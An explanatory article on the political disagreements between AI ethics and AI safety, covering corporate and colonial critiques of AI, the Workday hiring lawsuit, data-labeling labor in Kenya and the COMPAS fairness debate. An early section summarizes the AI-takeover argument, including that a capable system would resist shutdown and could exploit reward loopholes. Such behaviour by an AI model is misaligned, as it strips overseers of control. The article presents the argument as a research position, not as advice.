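# The Politics of AI Ethics and AI Safety: Theories of Power and Preferred Remedies

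## The two fields and what they disagree about politically

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. AI ethics studies harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. AI safety studies how to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including misuse and loss of human control. The names are easy to confuse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that November that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) starts from that admission.

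People in the two fields often disagree about politics as well as about risk. Many people in AI ethics attribute harm to capitalism, racism and colonial history. Many in AI safety judge a policy by its effects on everyone, present and future, and look to expert institutions to act on that judgment. The two groups therefore also disagree about why AI companies race one another, whether to work with them, what governments may do with their products, what workers need and which laws to pass.

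### Origins and institutions

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to earlier research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory (social criticism concerned with whose interests an institution serves) and science and technology studies (research on how social choices shape machines). AI ethics gained momentum when organizations began using algorithmic systems and the harms became visible, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). The field's two main conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency, both date from 2018.

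The three nouns in the second conference's name describe much of what the field does. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models, accountability researchers ask who must answer for a harm in law or within an institution, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system fails, AI ethics researchers tend to see the product of a whole social arrangement that encodes and spreads old inequities. On this view, better code is at most part of the remedy, and researchers also call for regulation and for affected people to have a say in design.

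AI safety began with arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines far more intelligent than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into a technical agenda of five problems. A system may damage things its designers forgot to mention, collect its reward through a loophole, do harm while trying things out, or fail when conditions no longer resemble its training data. Its work may also be too much or too difficult for people to check. Effective altruism, a movement and a strand of moral philosophy about doing the most good with the resources one has, strongly influenced which problems the field put first. Much of the research comes from company laboratories, nonprofit institutes and individuals, who often publish it as preprints or blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the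 Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they added work from 35 laboratories and researchers to their collection of papers.

Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, sets out the central argument. Humans could build a machine vastly superior to themselves in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and this may happen soon. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may pursue something else at human expense. Two theses support that last step. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals require the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, so a sufficiently capable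 system would resist shutdown whatever its purpose. Bristow and colleagues think one of the root differences between the fields is how much credence people give to such uncontrollable agents. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, dismisses the danger as an "adrenalizing ghost story".

The disagreement between the fields became a public quarrel in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but researchers in AI ethics protested that it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already doing. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It holds that because talent, money and attention are finite, a focus on remote catastrophe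 postpones justice for people whom existing systems already hurt. They pair it with an opposing complaint, the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity often lack the precision an engineer would need to change a model.

In reply to the distraction argument, Häggström suggests that attention may not be fixed, since alarm about one kind of AI risk can bring readers and money to the whole subject. Häggström, who has a side in the dispute, also reports that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Competition for funding feeds the quarrel, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) is surely right to call a purely financial explanation simplistic. Roytburg and Miller say the remaining difference is that safety researchers treat aligning AI with human values as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose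 values and interests the system serves in the first place.

### Political and ethical terms

A structural critique attributes harm to lasting arrangements of ownership, race or empire instead of to individual error or malice. In AI ethics, the most common target is capitalism, a system in which private owners control productive assets and run them for profit while most other people live by selling their labor. Critics of capitalism hold that much of the harm comes from the system's normal operation. A firm that underpays the people who label its training data may be doing what competition rewards, and replacing its chief executive would change little.

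Racial capitalism is the thesis that capitalism developed through racial hierarchy, especially in slavery and colonial labor, and still profits from it. On this view, racism is part of how the economy assigns bad work and low pay, and economic growth will not end it. Colonialism means the rule of one people over the land, labor and resources of another. Writers on AI extend the word to present-day relations in which companies from rich countries draw data, minerals and cheap labor from poor ones. This extension is disputed because a contract with an outsourcing firm, however unequal, is not conquest.

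Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in the research agenda of AI safety and prioritarian or egalitarian ones in that of AI ethics. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of aggregative consequentialism, the view that acts and policies are right or wrong according to the sum of their effects on everyone's wellbeing. Suppose that a tool for screening job applications spares 10,000 applicants a long wait, a benefit of one unit of wellbeing each, and wrongly keeps 50 people out of work, a loss of 100 units each. The total is 10,000 − 5,000 = +5,000, so a utilitarian would favor the tool. A prioritarian gives extra weight to people who are badly off. If the 50 are such people and their losses count triple, the total becomes 10,000 − 15,000 = −5,000, and a prioritarian would reject the tool. Both would prefer a tool that kept the gain and spared the 50, so they disagree only when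 no such tool exists or nobody is willing to pay for it. An egalitarian may object to the gap between winners and losers whatever the totals.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Such a risk weighs heavily in any calculation that adds up effects on all people. It weighs even more under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should matter greatly, or most, in present decisions. A longtermist can-conclude that slightly reducing the chance of extinction outweighs very large benefits to people now alive. People who aren't longtermists also have reason to fear extinction, because it would kill everyone living today. Bristow and colleagues note that "existential" is used more broadly in AI ethics, where it can refer to threats to the existence of a particular community.

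Technocratic governance is rule-making led by specialists and justified by their expertise. In the licensing of medicines, for example, specialists decide whether a drug is safe, and few voters would want to make that decision themselves. Defenders of the same approach to AI point to the difficulty of the subject. Critics reply that experts have their own interests and blind spots, and that questions such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it have no technical answer.

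### Four questions about power

A theory of power is an account of who can make others act, by what means, and how that could change. Most people have one without stating it. Their answers to four questions about a specific case, such as an automated hiring system, reveal it: who owns the system, who is subject to it, who can stop it, and what would change that?

The company that owns an AI system doesn't always control the decisions made with it. Workday, an American software company, sells features that compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications fit, and bring past applicants to recruiters' attention. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. Workday is defending a discrimination suit over these features, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its argument that each customer turns the features on and configures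 them, recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, and Workday is a vendor that made none of the decisions. Because one company owns the software and thousands of others control the jobs, each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

The people subject to the system are the job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is over 40 and brought the suit, sent more than 100 applications to companies on Workday's platform and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). He alleges that the tools penalize older candidates. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided the question. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines a different vendor, pymetrics, and its recommendations to 156 employers with combined annual revenue of $225 billion. About 31% of Black applicants had applied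 to at least one position where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants, which in employment law means that it passed them at a markedly lower rate. When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, an applicant rejected by one may also be rejected by the next.

An employer can turn a feature off, and the vendor can withdraw it. A recruiter could overrule a recommendation, although the employers in the pymetrics study typically rejected the applicants whom the system did not recommend. An applicant can do very little alone and may not even know that a feature was used. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The company uses this to cast doubt on whether its software did the harm. The similarity also illustrates that applicants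 cannot tell from outside whether software or a person rejected them.

Courts and legislatures have more leverage. The European Union's data protection law restricts certain fully automated decisions. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that a federal court in May 2025 allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue age discrimination claims against Workday together. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June 2026 a judge also let claims under California law proceed, because the company has its headquarters there. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group pursuing age claims and not to let the plaintiffs represent wider classes of applicants. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored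 or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The outcome matters to the applicants because few people can afford to sue a software company over one lost job.

Political views show most in the answers to the fourth question, what would change that. Someone who blames poor measurement will want independent experts to test the tool before an employer may use it. A civil-rights lawyer will want the vendor to share the employer's liability. A trade unionist may say that neither goes far enough, because even an accurate and unbiased filter leaves the employer in sole charge of who works and on what terms. The unionist may ask for a contract that gives workers a veto over such tools. These remedies are partly compatible. But *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) raises a difficulty for independent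 testing, because applicants may care who decides and what they can do about a rejection. If so, even a strict performance standard would leave part of their complaint unanswered.

AI safety researchers ask the same questions mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies own these models, and if Häggström's argument holds, everyone is potentially subject to them. The most important question is then who can stop the models, because researchers fear that nobody can, including the owners.

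### Industry, the state and labor

The positions differ most in three attitudes, the first of which is toward industry. People in AI ethics tend to be adversarial toward it. They hold developers responsible for what they build, and many suspect that talk of extinction serves the companies' interests. Bristow and colleagues list the reasons for this suspicion: such talk makes a product sound powerful, attracts investors, invites rules that only large firms can afford, and distracts legislators from copyright, wages and surveillance. People in AI safety more often see developers as caught in a competition that no developer can leave on its own, and many work inside the companies or with them.

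Writers in AI ethics see the state both as a source of protection, through civil-rights and labor law, and as a customer for the facial recognition and predictive tools they oppose. Writers in AI safety more often see it as the one body able to make rival developers slow down together, or as a competitor in a race between nations. On labor, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find current working conditions much more prominent in AI ethics, while attempts to imagine the world after machines match people at most tasks belong to AI safety.

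These are tendencies, and plenty of people combine them. A researcher can fear an AI takeover and also distrust every company that warns of one. Neither field has a platform or a leader who could commit its members to a position, and both include people on the left and the right. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* mentions an AI bill on which Steve Bannon, the nationalist former adviser to Donald Trump, and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side.

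Some opinion on AI falls outside both fields. An earlier essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counted people with business and security motives as a third faction, beside those who worry about the far future and those alarmed by present harms. *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, September 2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, divides the scene differently. Its "doomers" include Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, whose critics find it hypocritical that he also runs the AI company Anthropic. Their opponents are accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who want faster development and little regulation. AFP places large companies that speak of caution while they keep building, including Google and Microsoft, between the two. The guide names nobody from AI ethics, although it mentions opposition to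 data centers across the United States. The accelerationists accuse the doomers of providing cover for companies that want regulation in order to crush their rivals, a complaint that would be familiar in AI ethics. Andreessen's camp concludes that there should be less regulation, whereas critics in AI ethics who share the suspicion usually want more of it, aimed at what the companies are doing now.

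## AI as an extension of corporate and colonial power

In a 2020 *Nature* essay titled "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power", the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri objects that "good" and "fair" can be defined in many ways. The people who build a system usually choose the definition too, and can nearly always find one that the system meets. This is harder to do with the question about power, because it concerns who gains control over whom once the system is in use.

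*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm estimated each patient's need from the past cost of their treatment, so it turned Black patients away more often than white patients. One remedy is to replace cost with a better measure of illness. The paper also argues that health systems bought the tool because they put saving money ahead of reducing inequality. A corrected algorithm would help many patients, but the same health systems would still decide its purpose.

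Structural critics have answered Kalluri's question in two main ways. Some describe how a few companies came to control the AI industry and much of the politics around it. Others place those companies in the history of colonialism.

### From market power to political power

In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, gives a detailed account of corporate power over AI (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The account begins around 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had both, and they hired the researchers who knew how to use them. Size then became the field's usual measure of progress. Developers of large models need enormous numbers of specialized chips, and most rent them through the cloud from other companies. The leading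 providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

This dependence lets the providers profit from their challengers. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, OpenAI promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and give Microsoft a share of its revenue (20% in mid-2025). Anthropic made arrangements with Amazon and Google. In 2023, large technology companies provided two-thirds of all investment in generative AI startups.

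Large technology companies also gain an advantage from their control of data and distribution. Meta can use the photographs and videos its users upload without paying for them. Google can put a new model into its search engine, Microsoft into its office software and Apple into its phones, and each reaches a vast number of people without having to attract new users. A consulting firm that already runs on Google's cloud will find it easiest to sell Google's model to its clients, including governments.

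The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a new model in January 2025 lends this some support. The model was comparable to OpenAI's latest but had needed far less computing power. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17%, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Brennan and colleagues conclude that cheap models benefit whoever owns the products and the data centers.

The next step in the argument is that market power leads to political influence. In January 2025 a bipartisan group of legislators in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, proposed several bills on the centers' transparency, sustainability and costs. A political action committee connected to the industry's lobbying group gave state legislators more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the remaining one, which would have allowed but not required studies of the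 effect on water and farmland. These events don't prove that the money changed any votes, and the sum is small for an industry of this size.

Tax law provides firmer evidence of corporate power. At least 32 American states offer data centers tax exemptions or other subsidies, partly because companies say they will otherwise build elsewhere. Indiana exempts data centers for up to fifty years from the sales tax on electricity, which residents pay at 7%. A 1,000-megawatt center would spend about $492.6 million a year on power, so the state would give up about $34.5 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over the full fifty years. Yet a Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites could not recall tax incentives ever deciding a choice. If this is typical, some states are paying for investment they would have received anyway, and the companies' bargaining power rests partly on a threat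 that legislators could ignore.

At the national level, companies have cited the risk of losing to China to oppose a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Subsidies and the absence of new rules help the largest companies grow, which gives them more to spend on the next dispute. But they don't win every dispute, and an American court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

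Brennan and colleagues argue that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, keeps this process going. Investors will tolerate years of losses if the expected returns are large enough. Governments postpone rules for existing products, or hurry to support the companies, because something far more important seems to be coming. The promise of AGI can also excuse present harm. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has suggested that building more data centers is the better bet because people are badly organized to deal with climate change. Nurses and teachers lose authority to engineers in decisions about hospitals and schools. Brennan and colleagues also suspect, as many in AI ethics do, that warnings of extinction help the companies too.

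The belief that AGI is near can be profitable to the people who spread it and still be true. As evidence that AGI was remote, the paper cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce it. Models have improved enormously since then, especially in mathematics and software, and the paper's picture of a technology that often fails at basic tasks is out of date. But the paper also said that its case against the industry holds whether or not the technology works. That case is more pressing if the technology does work, because control over a capable system is worth more.

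The claim that warnings of extinction serve AI companies is weaker. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, and large parts of the industry fought it until the governor vetoed it. If such warnings simply served the companies, they should have welcomed the bill. A defender of the claim could reply that companies benefit from general alarm but resist the specific laws it leads to. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that regulation was essential, but according to Brennan and colleagues, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. This reply is plausible, but it means that alarm also leads to laws the companies dislike.

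### The colonial argument

Much of the corporate account could also apply to railroads or oil. The colonial argument is more specific about who is harmed and why those people live where they do.

Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google's laboratory DeepMind, take the idea of coloniality from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano and others. Coloniality is the pattern of power that remains after colonial rule ends. It affects who holds authority, who profits from whose work, and whose knowledge counts. They also borrow the distinction between a metropole, which makes the decisions, and a periphery, which has to live with them. In their view, a technology company can be a metropole as much as a state can.

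The best-known version of the argument concerns data. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) reject the popular comparison of data with oil because data about human life, unlike oil, doesn't exist until somebody arranges for people to shop, travel, work and talk in ways that leave a record. They call these arrangements data relations and expect them to become as ordinary as the relation between employer and employee. Companies now treat the record of people's lives as free for the taking, as European colonizers treated inhabited land.

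Couldry and Mejias say they do not mean "colonialism" as a metaphor, for historical reasons. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) follows historians who hold that slavery, plantations and seized land supplied much of the material and many of the management methods of industrial capitalism. Couldry and Mejias think the appropriation of data may likewise be preparing a new stage of capitalism. On this view, the problem extends beyond a few rogue companies, and deleting an app achieves little. They welcome European data protection law as a challenge to the industry's assumptions, but it relies on individual consent, which means little when companies can combine many sources to draw conclusions about a person. They want society to regulate data extraction itself.

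Mohamed and colleagues describe workers around the world who label images and text for AI for very low pay, often in countries with limited labor law. They acknowledge that the work also provides income and flexible hours.

The journalist Billy Perrigo documented one such case in *Time* magazine in January 2023. OpenAI needed labeled examples to train a filter that would keep violent and sexual material out of ChatGPT. It hired Sama, an outsourcing company whose employees in Nairobi, Kenya, read and labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the work had mentally scarred them and that the company's counseling was inadequate. Sama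 disputed parts of this account, saying that the workload was 70 passages a shift, that the top rate of pay was $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the contract price also had to cover overheads and other staff. Even by Sama's figures, the best-paid of these workers took home less than a third of the hourly rate OpenAI paid.

AI depends on hardware made from minerals. In an interview with Hao (2021), *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, the scholar Kate Crawford says that AI is the opposite of artificial because it comes from the earth's crust and the labor of human bodies. Old electronics also end up in poor countries. The Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, Ghana, takes in an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, though most discarded electronics are unrelated to AI.

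The last part of the argument is about rules. Some companies test products abroad because the law at home would forbid the tests or protect people better, a practice known as ethics dumping. The British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the choice partly to weaker data protection, and note that international outrage came only after Western democracies were affected. International standards also come mostly from rich countries. Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing AI ethics guidelines. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because it did not reflect their priorities.

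### An African program for AI safety

Some scholars in the Global South have asked for a share in AI safety, although this argument might seem a reason to dismiss it as a concern of the metropole. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) define safety broadly enough to include existential risk, job losses, biased models and environmental damage. They complain that African views have had little influence on international discussions of AI safety.

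The proposed plan for AI safety in Africa has five parts. Governments would base AI policy on the human rights of the people most exposed to harm. An African AI safety institute would test models and study risks on the continent. Schools and public campaigns would teach people how AI works and how it can mislead them. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages, because a detector that works only in English will miss incitement to violence in Oromo. The African Union would hold a yearly forum where its 55 members could agree on standards and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

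Africa is far from having the capacity to run the proposed safety institute. One index found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, even counting the work of private groups. Africa also has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers can hardly run the large automated tests that safety institutes elsewhere perform on frontier models. The proposed institute would therefore have to obtain computing power, very likely from the companies whose products it was testing.

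The plan also doesn't fit a simple division between a powerful center and a passive periphery. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that their own governments will use facial recognition against opponents. The outsourced digital work that critics call exploitative employs many people in Kenya, who could lose it as AI takes over customer service and similar tasks. A worker in Nairobi can reasonably want better pay for this work and also fear losing it.

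### What "colonial" adds to "exploitative"

The Nairobi case fits the ordinary meaning of exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of somebody's weak position. Mohamed and colleagues would add that "exploitative" doesn't explain why the position is weak. They connect the state of labor law in many poor countries, and the wage gap that makes outsourcing profitable, to colonial rule. Calling the case colonial also changes the remedy. If Sama had tripled its wages, the exploitation would have lessened or ended, but Kenyans would still have had no say in how OpenAI built its models or which rules applied to them.

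This is a real addition on labor and rules. It is less convincing on data, because a student in Ohio and a farmer in Kenya may give up the same information to the same app. Couldry and Mejias accept this in an earlier article, *Data Colonialism*, where they write that the appropriation operates wherever people are attached to the infrastructure of connection. But if everyone with a phone is colonized, the word no longer singles out the peoples who lived under colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias raise a related question about "technocolonialism", Mirca Madianou's term for data practices in humanitarian aid, and the same question can be asked of data colonialism. They ask how the idea applies to poor people in rich countries, and whether it can do so without losing its special connection to the Global South.

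Other critical scholars also have doubts about the colonial framing. Some contributors to *Critiques of Data Colonialism* (Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues, 2024) would rather study colonization as an actual system of violent oppression that left its own legacy in data. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 against calling every unequal relation between countries neocolonial, because this portrays formerly colonized peoples as victims who cannot act for themselves. *Against decolonial reductionism*, written by scholars who want to decolonize research on data, also cautions against invoking decolonial ideas too loosely. Calzati's *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* objects that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence, detached from its material history.

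Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what colonialism did over the long run, which was to take resources and make the taking seem normal, and they agree that the methods, intensity and scale have changed. They add that an explanation based on capitalism alone repeats an old mistake, because it leaves out the plantations and forced labor from which industrial capitalism grew. The historical point is strong, but it concerns the origins of capitalism and doesn't show that today's data collection is a form of conquest. People can accept all of the history and still find the comparison offensive or unhelpful.

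### Whether the account can be shown wrong

Brennan and colleagues argue that the large cloud companies win if computing power stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because their costs fall and demand rises. Both claims may be true, but a theory that predicts the same winner whatever happens is hard to test. A theory is also hard to test if it treats a company's support for regulation as capture and its opposition as raw power.

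The corporate account is testable if its defenders say beforehand what would count against it. Such evidence would include the rise of a leading developer that did not rely on the big companies for computing, money or customers, a run of strict laws passed over the industry's determined opposition, or a sustained fall in cloud companies' profits while the use of AI kept growing. DeepSeek met part of the first condition, at least outside the United States. Brennan and colleagues respond that DeepSeek is widely believed to have drawn on the output of an OpenAI model, and that cutting-edge work still takes vast computing power.

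Researchers could test whether colonial history matters in its own right by checking whether data work is more common in former colonies than wages, internet access and language would predict. Mohamed and colleagues observe that many data workers live in former colonies, but low wages would draw this work to poor countries on any theory. The comparison is also difficult because controlling for language would remove some of the effect of colonial history. Kenya, for example, attracts outsourced work partly because many Kenyans speak English, and they speak English because Britain ruled the country.

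### China

The corporate account, in which companies become rich and then bend the state to their purposes, fits the United States best. In China, the government sets goals for the industry and can discipline even the largest companies, so corporate lobbying explains little about why Chinese AI develops as it does. The colonial vocabulary is also harder to apply to China, which did not colonize Africa or the Americas and had unequal treaties forced on it by foreign powers in the nineteenth century.

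Couldry and Mejias deny that their theory applies only to the West. They count Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies whose business depends on extracting data, and they fault Michael Kwet, who writes about "digital colonialism" in southern Africa, for paying too little attention to Chinese firms there. Kwet replies that American companies have far greater reach worldwide. Calzati disputes Couldry and Mejias's account of China and attributes the spread of data collection to a digital form of rationality, which would operate under both private and state control.

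The colonial account explains the conduct of Chinese companies abroad better than it explains Chinese policy at home. Segun and colleagues describe American and Chinese strategies in Africa as something of a digital land grab. Huawei has planned to invest $430 million in data centers on the continent, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion program in Kenya. An African government that runs its services on foreign companies' machines may find it costly to switch suppliers and difficult to protect its citizens' data from a foreign state. Because these risks are much the same whether the supplier answers to shareholders or to a ruling party, Segun and colleagues want African countries to bargain as a group with both kinds of supplier.

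## Race, policing and prisons: the abolitionist critique

Abolitionists want to do away with police and prisons rather than improve them. Several American scholars and organizers who write about race and AI hold this view, unlike colleagues in AI ethics who also document racial bias in police software but hope to correct it.

### The New Jim Code

The laws and customs known as Jim Crow segregated Black people in the American South between the 1890s and the 1950s. In *The New Jim Crow*, the legal scholar Michelle Alexander argues that mass imprisonment has created a new racial caste system. The law no longer mentions race, but it permits discrimination against people with criminal records, who are disproportionately Black. In *Race after Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) adds a further stage, the "New Jim Code". Benjamin uses the term for new technologies that reproduce existing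 inequities but that people promote and see as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era.

The appeal to objectivity has a precedent in the nineteenth century, when social scientists presented crime statistics as impartial evidence that Black people were inferior. A more recent example is California's gang database. An audit found that 87% of the people listed were Black or Latino and that the list included babies under one, some recorded as "self-described gang members". Anyone on the list faces more surveillance and loses some rights.

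The New Jim Code does not depend on mistakes like the listing of babies in a gang database. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer and abolitionist Nabil Hassein (2017) considers software that often fails to detect Black faces. The usual remedy is to train the software on more varied photographs, and Scientific American has published a proposal for police that combines this with a minimum similarity score for every match. Hassein asks who would benefit. Police in Baltimore used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death in 2015, and software that recognized Black people reliably would have helped them identify more. For someone who regards the police as an oppressor, software that fails to detect Black faces offers some protection.

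Errors do serious harm too. The Federation of American Scientists describes a retailer whose false matches led to the search of an 11-year-old girl, and a white grandmother in Tennessee whom police wrongly jailed for nearly six months. More accurate software would prevent some of these errors. It would also help police find the people they are looking for, and whether that is a harm depends on one's view of the police. But people can support a ban without accepting abolitionist premises. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organization, argues for prohibiting police use of facial recognition because agencies often ignore the rules for using it and sometimes conceal that they used it.

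### COMPAS and the measures of fairness

The best-known dispute about accuracy and race concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' arrests in the two years after scoring. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4 as "higher risk" and counts a new arrest as reoffending.

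| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share labeled higher risk among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share labeled low risk among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

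ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error by ProPublica had raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the first and last rows of the table but has little effect on the error rates.

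The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by an identity:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, an imperfect tool cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for the two groups.

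Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,200 people, 60% of those a tool labels high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool misses 35% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In the group with a base rate of 50%, 600 people reoffend and the tool labels 390 of them high risk. Since those 390 are 60% of everyone labeled, the tool also labels 260 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, or about 43%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, the tool labels 234 of the 360 people who reoffend and 156 of the 840 who do not, or about 19%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive it in the group with the higher base rate.

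A reformer therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up. A reformer could keep the label equally reliable for both races and equalize the false positive rates, but on the Broward figures the tool would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. A different cutoff for each race could equalize both error rates instead, but the label would no longer be equally reliable. In the example, if both groups had a false positive rate of 30% and the same false negative rate as before, a high-risk label would be correct 68% of the time in one group and 48% in the other.

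Chouldechova thinks this last option may be best in some cases because of how courts use the label. If courts sentenced every low-risk defendant to one year and every high-risk defendant to three, then with ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who do not. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, a false negative may be the more serious error, and a reformer could reasonably choose a different option.

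Benjamin rejects the choice, objecting that even researchers who want fair algorithms measure them against the crime rate, which is a product of selective policing and punishment. Benjamin argues that a prediction that matches the current crime rate "is still unjust", and would instead compare predictions with each group's share of the population. Chouldechova considered a similar standard, which would label the same proportion of every group high-risk, but set it aside as difficult to justify for predicting reoffending.

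Part of Benjamin's objection is about measurement. The COMPAS data record arrests, and many crimes don't lead to one. Chouldechova cites federal figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of each group in the example reoffend, but police catch five-sixths of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 30%, and policing would account for the whole difference. Nobody knows how much of the difference in Broward County arose this way. Chouldechova calls the problem a key limitation and hopes to solve it with further research.

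Better data would not answer the rest of the objection. Benjamin notes that risk questionnaires ask about work, money and neighborhood, all of which discrimination affects. On this view, a high score partly measures how much racism has already damaged someone's chances, and a court then punishes the person for that damage. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), which reanalyzes the COMPAS data, offers some support. Among people in the same risk category, it found no racial gap in new arrests at first. After about nine months, a gap appeared in the low-risk group, possibly because of differences in housing, employment and social support. Heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could produce the same pattern, and the analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone who attributes the gap to housing and jobs could also favor keeping the score and using it to decide who gets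 help.

### How predictions can confirm themselves

Predictive policing programs forecast where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, and a police department sends its one spare patrol to whichever has more recorded crime. If one neighborhood starts with a single extra recorded crime, the patrol goes there, finds more crime and records it, which widens the gap in the records. After a year, that neighborhood may look far more dangerous than the other, even though residents of both have behaved the same way. Because of this feedback loop, Benjamin says that crime prediction algorithms should be called "crime production algorithms".

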